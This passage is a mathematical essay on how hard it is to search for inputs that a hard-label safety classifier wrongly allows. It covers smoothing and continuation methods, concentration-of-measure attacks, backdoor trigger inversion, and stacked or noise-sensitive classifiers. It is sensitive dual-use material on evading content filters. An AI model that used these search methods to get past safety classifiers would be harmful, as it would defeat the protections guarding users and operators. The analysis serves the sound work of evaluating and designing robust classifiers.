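A hard-label classifier can't satisfy the convexity condition if its accepted region contains even a small solid ball. Once δ is small enough, every noisy copy of an input near the ball's centre is accepted, so the smoothed verdict is flat there and its curvature is zero. This doesn't matter to a searcher who only wants to enter the region, because every input in the flat area is already accepted. With Gaussian noise the curvature is tiny rather than zero, which doesn't matter for the same reason. In the two-interval example at σ = 0.2, the curvature at −4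 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and that point is already 10σ inside the accepted interval.

The jump at the boundary is a more serious problem, because the theorem requires a Lipschitz function, one whose value changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance. A hard label jumps from 0 to 1 over no distance, so no finite L is large enough. Hazan and colleagues use L to show that smoothing over a radius δ changes the function's value by at most δL, so a good solution to the smoothed problem is also a good solution to the original. Without that bound, an input could lie in a very thin blocked region while nearly all its noisy copies are accepted. A searcher can get around this by submitting a few of those copies.

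The jump also removes any lower limit on the target's width, and this problem has no such remedy. A function with Lipschitz constant L that reaches 1 at some point stays above ½ for a distance of at least 1/(2L) around it, but a hard-label classifier's target could be 0.2 wide or 0.0002 wide, so no noise scale is certain to reveal it. Hazan and colleagues' explicit query count for value feedback contains L⁴, so it grows without bound as the edge sharpens.

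Even if the jump were slightly blurred, the guarantee would be weak in high dimensions. The smoothed verdict can vary by at most 1, so at the largest radius, where the convex zone covers the whole search area, m can't exceed 8/D², where D is the area's diameter. For images with 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, D² is 10,000, so m is at most 0.0008 and the term n²/m² alone exceeds 10¹⁴. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of queries, so a real search might need far fewer.

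Even a function that met every condition would leave the target problem unsolved. The theorem guarantees only the best value, which every accepted input has on a hard-label classifier, so the path to −4 in the two-interval example counts as a complete success.

### Lowering the noise at every step

The standard algorithm finishes climbing at one noise scale before moving to the next. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, save time by changing the position and the noise together, for example by multiplying the noise scale by 0.999 after every step. They describe Hazan and colleagues' family of functions as small and hard to check for, and they prove a weaker result for a much wider class. With a well-chosen schedule, their method needs about as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, but it guarantees only finding a point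 where the original function's slope is nearly zero.

This conclusion is trivial for a hard-label classifier. The slope is exactly zero at every input away from the boundary, so the blocked input where the search begins already satisfies it. The theorem also assumes that the function is Lipschitz and that its gradient changes gradually, but a hard label has neither property.

A single-loop search can behave differently in the two-interval example because it lowers the noise without first reaching the peak. If it starts at x = 2 and the noise falls quickly, it may still be on the right-hand side when the target's own peak appears, and climb that peak. If the noise falls slowly, the search will have moved into the harmless interval by then. Success depends on the starting point and the noise schedule, and Iwakiri and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish which interval the search will reach.

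### Transforming the objective before smoothing

Recent work offers stronger guarantees by changing the function before averaging it. Smoothing moves a function's highest point away from its original position. Raising the function f to a large power N, or replacing it with e^(Nf), makes the highest values dominate the average and moves the smoothed peak back toward that position. Xu (2024) proves in *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* that if f is continuous on a bounded domain and has a single highest point, then for large enough N every peak of the smoothed function lies as close as desired to that point, even if the noise never shrinks. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, Xu (2025) shrinks the noise as well, because heavy noise helps a search that is far from the peak and light noise helps it settle accurately.

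*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a broad family of transforms that preserve the order of values and widen the ratios between them. It also allows other kinds of noise.

None of these transforms helps with a hard label. Suppose a transform T turns 0 into a and 1 into some larger number b. A verdict is always 0 or 1, so T(f) = a + (b − a)f. Averaging over noise gives

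E[T(f(x + σu))] = a + (b − a)f_σ(x).

This is the old smoothed verdict multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. At every noise scale, its peaks are in the same places as before, so the continuation path is the same. With e^(Nf) and N = 10, the slope becomes about 22,000 times steeper, but the sampling error grows at least as much, so the searcher saves no queries. The power transform changes nothing, because 0ᴺ = 0 and 1ᴺ = 1. In the two-interval example at σ = 5, the peak remains at −3.86 for every N. Xu's theorem doesn't contradict this, because a hard-label classifier is not continuous and has no single highest point.

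*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (Gal, Wu Fung and Haber, 2026) adds a further step by averaging an exponential of the function and then taking a logarithm. The logarithm preserves the order of values, so again the peaks don't move, although the steps towards them change length. The paper's practical algorithm would fail even sooner, because it averages gradients of the original function, which are zero for a hard label.

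The rescaling argument applies only to the transform. Different noise produces a different smoothed verdict, and Jang and colleagues favour distributions that make very large changes more often than Gaussian noise does. But this doesn't make the two-interval search succeed. With Cauchy noise, one such distribution, the target gets its own peak only below a scale of about 1.6, slightly later in the noise removal than with Gaussian noise.

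The published gains come from functions that take many different values. On the 500-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test with many local peaks, Jang and colleagues' best method finished with a squared error of 0.04, against 5.98 for Xu's exponential method. But a simpler smoothing method with no transform reached 0.28, and Jang and colleagues' method without its variance reduction reached only 0.49. Much of the improvement on that test therefore came from less noisy slope estimates. The variance reduction subtracts a baseline from each value, which saves few queries on a hard label when most noisy copies are blocked.

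Suppose the classifier in the example instead revealed a score of 0.5 throughout the wide interval, 1 throughout the narrow one and 0 elsewhere. Smoothing alone at σ = 5 would put the peak at −3.71. The exponential transform would move it to 2.75 for N = 10, and to 3.10, inside the target, for N = 20. The transform succeeds here because the target has the highest score. A real safety classifier probably gives its most confident "harmless" scores to inputs that are harmless. If so, the same transform would draw a searcher who could see the scores more strongly to the wide interval.

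## Is there a theorem that covers every classifier?

The guarantees for continuation fail on a hard label because they require the function to be continuous, change gradually or have a single highest point. The nearest thing to a theorem that every classifier is searchable comes from work on *computational concentration of measure*, which places conditions on the inputs and on how common the mistakes are, but none on the classifier. When these conditions hold, a search that sees only yes-or-no answers can move a typical input into any set that is not too rare by changing only a small part of the input.

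### Most inputs are close to any set that isn't tiny

If you toss 10,000 fair coins, the chance of getting at least 5,117 heads is about 1 per cent. But the number of heads is rarely far from 5,000, and 99 per cent of results have at least 4,884. Changing 233 tails to heads is therefore enough to move almost any result into that rare 1 per cent.

The same thing happens with every set and every product distribution (one that draws each coordinate independently). The distance here is the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. Rudolf Ahlswede, Peter Gács and János Körner proved an early version, the "blowing-up lemma", in 1976. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) describes it as the first explicit use of the idea in information theory. A paper on quantum codes, *A strong converse for stabilizer codes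 over Pauli channels* (2026), gives a version with exact constants and a short proof.

Let S be a set of probability ε, and let D be the distance from a random input to the nearest member of S. Changing one coordinate changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality says that such a quantity falls t or more below its mean m with probability at most e^(−2t²/n), and rises t or more above it with at most the same probability. D is zero whenever the input is already in S, which happens with probability ε, so a fall of the full amount m can't be rarer than ε. Therefore

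m ≤ √((n/2) ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the mean distance is at most 152. Going up by another 152 covers all but 1 per cent of inputs, so 99 per cent of them lie within about 303 changes of S. (The coins needed only 233 because the general bound is slightly loose.)

Results like this account for much of the theory of adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises several, which show that however a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable parts, most points lie near a part other than their own. But knowing that a nearby member of S exists is little help in finding it, because there are about 10⁵⁸⁸ ways to choose 303 coordinates out of 10,000.

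### From existence to a search

Perhaps, then, nearby errors exist but take too long to find, as the factors of a large number do. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that a designer can't rely on this when inputs come from a product distribution and the error rate is a fixed fraction. Their search raises the error rate from μ to ρ in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most some fixed power of the quantities involved. On average it changes at most

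(2/μ)√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. Since the proof works for any classifier, cryptographic designs that do defeat a search must break one of its assumptions.

The formula is weak when errors are uncommon. For n = 10,000, μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, it allows about 46,000 changes to an input with only 10,000 coordinates. At that error rate, it is informative only for inputs with more than about 212,000 coordinates. The running-time bound grows as n¹² and exceeds 10⁶⁸ steps for the same values.

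*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed most of the weakness in the bound on the number of changes. Its theorem covers any set S that has probability at least ε under a product distribution, even if S is scattered in pieces across the space. The searcher must be able to sample from that distribution and check whether a given input belongs to S. Starting from a random input, the search reaches S with probability at least 1 − δ after changing at most a constant multiple of √(n ln(1/εδ)) coordinates, and it runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

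The classifier's verdict is enough to determine whether an input is in S if S is the accepted region, but if S is the target set, the searcher also needs to know whether the verdict was correct.

### Fixing one coordinate at a time

The proof grew out of work on coin-tossing protocols, in which many people each send a message and the messages together determine a random bit. An attacker who can replace a few messages wants to force the bit to be 1. The search treats the input's coordinates like these messages, going through them in order and deciding whether to keep or replace each one.

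The search makes this decision using a *partial expectation*, the chance of landing in S if the coordinates settled so far stay fixed and the rest are drawn at random from the distribution. This chance starts at ε and is either 0 or 1 once every coordinate is settled. The search can estimate it by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counting how often the result is in S.

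Always choosing the value with the highest partial expectation would lead into S. But in the earlier example it would set the first 5,117 coins to heads, changing about 2,560 of them, when 233 changes are enough for almost any result. To make fewer changes, the search uses a threshold λ. It replaces a coordinate with the best available value if that value would multiply the partial expectation by at least e^λ, or if the original value would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less. Otherwise it keeps the original.

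For example, suppose an input is five fair bits and S contains the strings with at least four 1s. S has probability 0.1875, and a suitable λ makes the two factors 2.27 and 0.44. The search starts from 00101.

| Bit | Original value | Chance if 0 | Chance if 1 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
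| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the first 0 would cut the chance to a third of its previous value, so the search replaces it. It replaces the second 0 for a similar reason. Keeping the 0 at the fourth bit lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.5, which is a small enough loss that the search keeps it. The search ends at 11101 after two changes, the fewest possible.

### Why ratios work and differences fail

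Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's earlier search also used partial expectations, but it compared them by subtraction. Suppose the chance of landing in S starts at ε = 0.01, and the search acts only on gains or losses of at least 0.02. If the first bit is 1, the chance becomes 0.02, and if it is 0, the chance becomes 0. Either way the change is only 0.01, so the search keeps the bit it was given. Half of all inputs start with 0, and the search can never move them into S.

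A smaller threshold avoids this but makes the search change too much. To keep the small losses from adding up to ε, the threshold has to be about ε/√n or less, which is 0.0001 for n = 10,000. Each replacement then guarantees a gain of only 0.0001, so climbing from 0.01 to 1 could take 9,900 replacements.

When the search uses ratios, it sets the first bit in this example to 1, because a 1 doubles the chance. A coordinate that the search keeps can reduce the chance only by a limited proportion, never to zero, so with exact partial expectations the search always ends in S.

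To count the changes, follow the logarithm of the partial expectation. It starts at ln ε and ends at ln 1 = 0, so it rises by ln(1/ε) in total. Each replacement contributes at least λ. The coordinates that the search keeps nearly cancel out, but not quite, because a 3 per cent gain followed by a 3 per cent loss leaves slightly less than before. On average this costs at most λ²/2 per coordinate. If K is the number of changes, then

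ln(1/ε) ≥ λE[K] − nλ²/2, so E[K] ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n), which gives

E[K] ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, λ is about 0.03 and the expected number of changes is at most 303. About 152 of these raise the chance from 0.01 to 1, by 3 per cent each, and the other 152 offset the small losses. The average distance to the nearest member of S is also at most 152, so the bound on the search is only twice the bound on that distance. Etesami and colleagues also prove a bound on unlucky cases, which implies that 99 per cent of searches with the same λ make fewer than about 607 changes.

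*Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gave a polynomial-time search for fair coins that comes as close as desired to the best possible result for any number of changes. The search can find the changes in Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's existence theorem, which showed that changing about 117 bits could turn half of all inputs into errors. For other product distributions, the guarantee for a small number of changes is much weaker. With n = 10,000 and an initial chance of 1 per cent, 100 changes raise it to at least 1.85 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for coins.

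All these counts assume that the searcher knows the partial expectations exactly, but estimating them takes many queries. Noticing a 3 per cent change in a chance of 0.01 requires measuring it to within, for example, 1 per cent of its value, which takes about a million queries. At a chance of 0.5, the same accuracy takes 10,000. Even then, estimating once for each of 10,000 coordinates takes 100 million queries, or 190 years at one a minute. If the chance becomes extremely small, the practical version of the search stops without a result, though this rarely happens. Gaussian smoothing needs far fewer queries in its favourable case, about 27,000 per gradient for the same number of coordinates, because each noisy copy carries information about every coordinate at once. This search has to settle the coordinates separately so that its guarantee holds for every possible S.

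### A continuation that can't get stuck

Etesami and colleagues' method works like a continuation, though they don't call it one. At the start, every coordinate is random, and the average verdict is the same for every input, as it would be under extremely heavy noise. Each step removes the randomness from one more coordinate, until none is left and the average equals the verdict.

Gaussian continuation reduces the noise on all coordinates together and keeps it centred on the current point. It can follow a curve of zero-slope points to a blocked input, as it did between the two symmetrical intervals. The coordinate-by-coordinate method cannot get trapped this way, because the partial expectation is the average of the values it could take once the next coordinate is fixed, so at least one choice for that coordinate does not lower it.

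However, the search is guaranteed only to reach S. When S is the accepted region, the search may still end at a harmless input, as the path to −4 did.

### Why nearby queries aren't enough

Simpler, non-adaptive methods, which choose all their queries in advance, can't give the same guarantee. Etesami and colleagues consider random strings of n numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a hidden list of signs a, the set S contains every string x for which the sum of the products aᵢxᵢ is zero or negative. About half of all strings are in S, so a random string has about an even chance of being there already. They prove that no non-adaptive method can reach S with probability much above one half for every choice of a if it makes only polynomially many queries, all within distance n^c of the starting string for some constant c < 1.

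With n = 10,000, a string outside S typically has a sum about 100 on the wrong side. Each correct flip lowers it by 2, so 50 well-chosen flips are enough. The chance that 50 random flips are all correct is about 1 in 10¹⁵. More flips improve the odds of reaching S. With 300 random flips the chance is about 1 in 300, so a few hundred blind guesses would probably work at this size. The exponential growth appears in longer strings. With a million coordinates and 3,000 random flips, the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁹.

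An adaptive method faces the same limit if it queries only points close enough to be its final answer. The search ends when a query lands in S, and every query before that returns "no". The searcher could therefore write the whole list of queries in advance, so being adaptive gives no advantage. To find a nearby member of S efficiently for every possible S, the searcher has to query some points that are too far away to be its final answer.

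Gaussian noise that reached the boundary also landed far beyond it. This theorem shows that any efficient method with a guarantee for every S needs such distant queries, so the problem is not limited to Gaussian smoothing. A particular classifier may still be easier to search from nearby.

### Independent coordinates

The independence assumption is the hardest to meet. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar colours. Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

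Dependence between bits can remove the nearby errors. Suppose one coin toss determines all 10,000 bits, so every input is either all 0s or all 1s. Each string has probability one half, yet the two are 10,000 changes apart. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the bits labels both correctly and withstands any 4,999 changes. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if a large share of the data's probability lies on a set of small volume, as it does here. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) applies ordinary concentration to images and rules out such clustering by requiring the density of each class to stay bounded as the number of pixels grows.

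*Concentration inequalities for Markov processes via coupling* (2008) describes intermediate cases, in which coordinates are dependent but most points still lie near any sizeable set. The share of points farther than a given distance from the set shrinks much more slowly as that distance grows than it does for independent coordinates.

Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent coordinates, but they count only the replacements as changes. After each replacement, the process generates the later coordinates again, taking the new value into account. In the one-coin example, replacing the first 0 with a 1 turns every later bit into a 1. This counts as one change, although the final string differs from all 0s in 10,000 places. The extended theorem therefore applies to steering an input while a process generates it, not to editing an input that the searcher already has.

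### A random start and a common enough mistake

The theorem guarantees success on most random inputs, but not on any particular one. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs from the distribution are blocked, a search with δ = 0.01 could fail on all of them and still satisfy the theorem. Setting δ to 0.00001 ensures that the search fails on at most 1 per cent of blocked inputs. This raises the limit on the number of changes only from about 607 to 803, but the running time also depends on 1/δ.

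A searcher interested in a particular input x could sample by adding independent noise to x. The probability ε would then be the smoothed verdict at x, and the theorem would apply. But the search would start from a noisy copy of x, and Gaussian noise changes every coordinate.

The number of changes also depends only weakly on ε. If S has a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the expected number rises from 303 to at most 526. The number of queries grows much faster, because finding even one member of S then takes a million random inputs on average. For the single mistake hidden among all strings of 100 bits, the formula allows 118 changes, which is more than the string has bits, and the search would need more queries than anyone could make. The theorem is therefore consistent with that counterexample.

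The probability of S also depends on which distribution is used. A picture made of independent random pixels looks like static. If the classifier is right to allow static, its target set has almost no probability under this distribution, however many harmful photographs it wrongly allows. An error rate measured on real requests can't be used as ε unless the coordinates of those requests are independent, which may be no truer of text than of photographs.

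### Changes that preserve meaning

For ε = 0.01, the bound on expected changes is 30 per cent of the coordinates when n = 100, 3 per cent when n = 10,000 and 0.3 per cent when n is a million. Long inputs therefore stay mostly intact. But the Hamming distance doesn't measure how large each change is, so turning a pixel from black to white counts the same as making it slightly lighter.

The guarantee is weaker for straight-line distance. When the coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers and ε = δ = 0.01, 99 per cent of inputs lie within about 4.7 of a member of S, whatever the dimension. Etesami and colleagues guarantee only that their search finds one within a distance that grows as n^(1/4) times powers of log n. They also let changes to some coordinates count more towards the distance than others. This might help to protect the important parts of an input, but the weight of each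 coordinate can depend only on the coordinates before it, and meaning often depends on later ones too.

The searcher can avoid relying on distance by making S the target set. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume this version, in which the searcher can look up the correct answer for any input. Every success is then a real mistake, even if the changes altered the input's meaning. But someone has to judge every input that the classifier allows during the search, which is 10 million judgements if it allows a tenth of the 100 million queries estimated earlier. Making S the accepted region avoids these judgements, but the only evidence that the final input is still harmful is then that most of its coordinates haven't changed.

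## Which classifiers give smoothing nothing to follow?

When coordinates are independent, the coordinate-by-coordinate search can reach even a scattered set of inputs, but it needs more queries as the set becomes rarer. If accepted inputs are rare enough, the searcher will never see a noisy copy pass, and every estimate of the smoothed verdict will be zero. Averaging can also fail when the verdict is noise-sensitive, meaning that tiny changes to an input flip it back and forth. About half of the noisy copies may then pass wherever the searcher looks, which leaves no slope to measure. A searcher who only takes averages can't overcome either problem. Rarity hinders every other kind of search too, but some noise-sensitive classifiers are extremely easy to get past with other methods.

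### One accepted input among many

Suppose a classifier accepts exactly one of H candidates. This is the yes-or-no version of the backdoor problem studied by Hwang and Seok, and any search strategy needs H − 1 queries in the worst case. Allowing the search to fail with probability δ doesn't help much, because it still needs ⌈(1 − δ)H⌉ − 1 queries. For a million candidates and a 50 per cent chance of failure, that is 499,999.

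Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers that behave this way. They made lists of 12, 24 and 48 small patterns, and for each pattern they trained networks with a backdoor that only that pattern triggers. The networks gave the intended answer in all 6,048 cases checked, so a searcher who sees only yes-or-no answers needs 11, 23 and 47 queries for the three lists. Ordinary training can therefore produce a classifier that forces a searcher to test patterns one at a time, at least when the trainer includes examples of every pattern that should not trigger the backdoor.

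The smoothed verdict of a needle does have a slope. For strings of bits, the usual noise keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a random one, so a smaller ρ means more noise. At ρ = 0.9 each bit changes 5 per cent of the time, because half of the replacements match the original. If x differs from the only accepted 100-bit string in j places, a noisy copy of x passes with probability

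0.05ʲ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ.

Correcting one bit of x makes the pass rate 19 times larger, so the slope always points towards the accepted string. With exact measurements, a searcher could follow it to that string. But a random starting string has about 50 wrong bits, which gives a pass rate of about 7 in 10⁶⁷. Replacing every bit with a random one raises the pass rate to about 1 in 10³⁰, but then it is the same for every x. Smoothing fails here only because measuring the slope would take too many queries.

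Starting close to the needle helps, but it also makes smoothing unnecessary. If x has three wrong bits, a noisy copy passes about once in 700,000 queries, even with the best choice of ρ. Trying every string that differs from x in exactly three places takes at most 161,700 queries.

### How rare is too rare?

A useful safety classifier can't accept just one input, because it has to allow ordinary requests. Its target set may still be tiny. Suppose a searcher can draw random inputs that are all harmful, so that every "allowed" verdict is a mistake, and let ε be the chance of drawing one that passes. The chance that m independent queries all fail is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). To bring this down to η, it is enough to make

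m = ln(1/η)/ε

queries. For ε = one in a million and η = 0.05, this is about 3 million queries, or 5.7 years at one a minute.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same formula for evaluators who test a model for rare unsafe behaviour, and gives 2,996 queries for ε = 0.001. (Srivastava presents this as a minimum, though the proof shows only that it is enough. The exact minimum is 2,995.)

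An adaptive search can do better if accepted inputs form a pattern. Srivastava constructs a set without a pattern by using a hash function, a rule that gives each input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random. The set contains every input whose number is below ε. However the searcher uses earlier answers, each new query is in the set with probability ε, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε. If ε is one in a million, 100,000 queries succeed at most 10 per cent of the time. The numbers of any m inputs must be independent, not just those of each pair, because several earlier answers together might otherwise give a clue about the next input.

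For most other sets, ε depends on how the searcher draws inputs. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow. A fault that appears only in snow has a small ε in testing, but an owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, a searcher who knows 60 bits of the 100-bit needle has about a trillion strings left to try instead of 10³⁰. Knowing where a classifier is likely to be weak can save more queries than any method of averaging. This knowledge doesn't help with a hash-like set either, because on average the set has the same ε under every distribution.

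### Small targets in trained networks

Research on backdoors provides some evidence about how hard small targets are to find in trained networks, because the researchers plant the target themselves. In trigger inversion, a defender with full access to a network follows its gradients to a pattern that sets off the backdoor. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) measured the "trigger effective radius", the smallest change to a working trigger that stops it working. Across ten types of backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with a smaller radius were generally harder to detect. Radius accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in detection scores (r² = 0.60).

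Their explanation is that a narrow target can be reached from fewer starting points and that a search taking large steps can jump over it. They prove a version of this for functions of one variable made of straight segments, where the chance of finding the highest point grows with the width of the peak around it.

Ten types of backdoor are a small sample, and they differ in more than radius. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they deliberately reduced a backdoor's radius, it still worked, but most such searches missed it. Those searches had access to gradients. A search with only yes-or-no verdicts has less information, so narrow targets should be at least as hard for it to find. The radius can't be zero, though, because a network's score is continuous. If a wrongly allowed input has a score clearly past the threshold, some of its neighbours are allowed too.

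The results of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors, are also mixed. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. But it often took a lot of computing power, and it could work poorly when several triggers led to the same label or when a trigger resembled ordinary data.

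The region that sets off a backdoor can be much larger than its designer intended. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored image classifiers after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. Other patterns that looked different from the original trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Abad and colleagues suggest that training teaches the network to respond to an internal feature that many patterns can produce.

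This makes truly isolated mistakes less likely in networks trained in the usual way. Hwang and Seok's networks had only one working trigger among the listed patterns, but the networks had been trained on all the others, and Hwang and Seok didn't check patterns outside the list. Abad and colleagues found the alternatives using internal network gradients, so a hard-label search might not find them.

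### Several classifiers in a row

An operator can let fewer harmful inputs through by using several classifiers and allowing an input only if all of them do. If three classifiers each wrongly allow 1 per cent of harmful inputs, and their mistakes are independent, one harmful input in a million gets through. An attacker sending random queries then needs about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 300 against one classifier. But if each classifier also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the three together may block almost 3 per cent.

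Correlated mistakes remove much of the benefit. If two layers each make mistakes with probability ε, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, both fail together with probability

ε² + rε(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and no correlation, this is 1 in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 makes it about 11 in 10,000.

Adding layers doesn't help with mistakes that every layer shares. Suppose each layer misses 1 per cent of harmful inputs, and a tenth of those misses are shared by every layer. Then 1 in 1,000 harmful inputs will pass any number of layers. With three layers, a searcher needs about 3,000 random queries, instead of the 3 million needed if the layers failed independently, and a fourth layer changes almost nothing. Classifiers trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so an operator should measure how often they fail together instead of multiplying their error rates.

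Adding layers can also make the gradient harder to estimate. Suppose there are three layers, each with a flat boundary at a distance of σ from a blocked input x. If the boundaries coincide, the smoothed verdict is 0.159, as with one layer, and estimating the gradient takes about 2.7n queries, where n is the number of values in the input. If the boundaries are at right angles to each other, the smoothed verdict falls to 0.159³, or about 0.004, and estimating the gradient to the same accuracy takes about 36n queries. For n = 10,000, that is 360,000 queries instead of 27,000. The gradient still points towards the region where all three layers allow the input.

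The number of tries a search needs multiplies across layers only if the verdict doesn't show which layer blocked the input. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks when it is right, a thief needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, a searcher can work on the layers one at a time if they examine separate parts of the input and the operator reports which layer blocked it.

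### A verdict that flips with every bit

Averaging can also fail on a classifier that accepts half of all inputs. For example, a parity classifier accepts a string if the number of 1s among k particular bits is even, so changing any one of those bits reverses its output.

If noise keeps each bit with probability ρ, all k bits survive with probability ρᵏ and the verdict stays the same. Otherwise at least one of them is random, which makes the number of 1s even half the time, whatever the other bits are. The smoothed verdict is therefore

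½ + ρᵏ(f(x) − ½).

The table shows the effect at ρ = 0.9. The last column gives the number of queries, 1/ρ²ᵏ, needed to reduce the sampling error to the pass rate's distance from one half.

| k | ρᵏ | Pass rate at an allowed input | Pass rate at a blocked input | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.674 | 0.326 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.5026 | 0.4974 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.500013 | 0.499987 | 1.4 billion |

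With less noise, the difference is easy to measure. At ρ = 0.99 and k = 100, the pass rates are 0.683 and 0.317. But this difference shows only that changing any one of the 100 bits would reverse the verdict and changing a second would reverse it again, so no direction steadily raises the pass rate.

Parities are useful for studying other rules because every rule on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities. Noise multiplies each parity in the sum by ρᵏ, where k is the number of bits it involves, so it quickly removes parities that involve many bits and mostly preserves those that involve few.

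### A verdict that survives noise

A half-space allows an input if a weighted sum of its coordinates is above a threshold. Its boundary is flat, which is the favourable case for smoothing. A bound used in *Noise Stability and Correlation with Half Spaces* (Mossel and Neeman, 2016) implies that, for Gaussian inputs, noise changes a half-space's verdict with probability at most arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the original and noisy inputs. At ρ = 0.9 this is about 14 per cent, however many coordinates there are. At the same ρ, noise changes the parity of 100 bits with a probability of almost 50 per cent.

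Mossel and Neeman prove that if a rule is noise-stable, fixing a random share of its input bits leaves a rule that has a reasonable chance of being noticeably correlated with some half-space. The converse also holds.

Their proof also shows that, for Gaussian inputs, the average squared slope of the smoothed verdict is at least as large as the variance of the pass rate across inputs. If the pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope has a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2 per unit of distance. A classifier whose pass rate varies a lot must therefore have a slope in some places for a search to follow, though measuring it still takes more queries in higher dimensions.

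The slope can point in different directions at different inputs. In one of Mossel and Neeman's examples, a classifier accepts everything inside a ball of radius √n, which contains about half of all Gaussian inputs in n dimensions. The classifier is noise-stable, but its covariance with any single half-space is at most 1/√n, so no single half-space approximates it well. A searcher can still follow the slope by measuring it again after each step, because it always points towards the centre of the ball.

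By the usual definition, a classifier that rarely accepts also counts as noise-sensitive, because its pass rate is close to zero for almost every input. Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, therefore propose a definition that accounts for rarity. It uses the part of a classifier made up of single-bit parities, which measures how strongly the verdict depends on individual bits. For any classifier that accepts a share ε of strings, the squared size of this part is at most 2ε² ln(1/ε). Keller and Klein prove that every half-space comes within a constant factor of this limit.

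A rare half-space is much easier to search than a rare hash-like set, although finding the first accepted input may take a million queries in either case. Inputs accepted by a half-space tend to lie on the same side of the starting point, so averaging enough of them gives a direction in which acceptances become more common. Averaging inputs accepted by a hash-like set gives no such direction.

### Hard to learn and easy to get past

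Parities are hard for neural networks to learn. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of an unknown, randomly chosen subset of d bits. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance across the possible parities shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ᵈ. At d = 30 that is about one in a billion, so the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct.

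*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines the source of such difficulty in tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent parities but, like ordinary neural networks, can't learn them efficiently by gradient descent. Under certain conditions these networks have no bad local minima. Learning a parity can still slow down at extremely flat saddle points, where the path downhill has almost no slope. These saddle points get flatter as the number of bits increases.

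A parity still isn't a good safety classifier. Half of all strings pass, so a searcher needs two random queries on average to find an accepted string. Finding one close to a particular blocked string is also easy. Suppose the parity depends on 100 of 10,000 bits and the searcher doesn't know which. The searcher can flip one bit of the blocked string at a time, in random order, restoring each bit before trying the next. This takes about 99 queries on average to reverse the verdict, and the accepted string differs from the blocked one in a single bit.

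A searcher who can choose queries can learn the whole rule by submitting a string of 0s and then each of the 10,000 strings with a single 1. Each verdict that differs from the first identifies a bit that counts. Gradient training is hard because it learns from averages over many inputs rather than from individual verdicts, and a parity's averages look the same whichever bits count.

The difficulty of learning a function is therefore not evidence that finding an accepted input is difficult. A learner has to predict the verdict on most inputs, but a searcher needs only one accepted input, or one wrongly allowed input if the goal is to reach the target set. For the search to be hard, accepted harmful inputs must also be rare. For example, a classifier could allow a harmful string only if 40 hidden parities all matched randomly chosen values. About one string in a trillion would pass, and because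 each rejection would rule out only one of the trillion combinations of values, adaptive queries would do little better than random ones.

### A smaller cost that is still large

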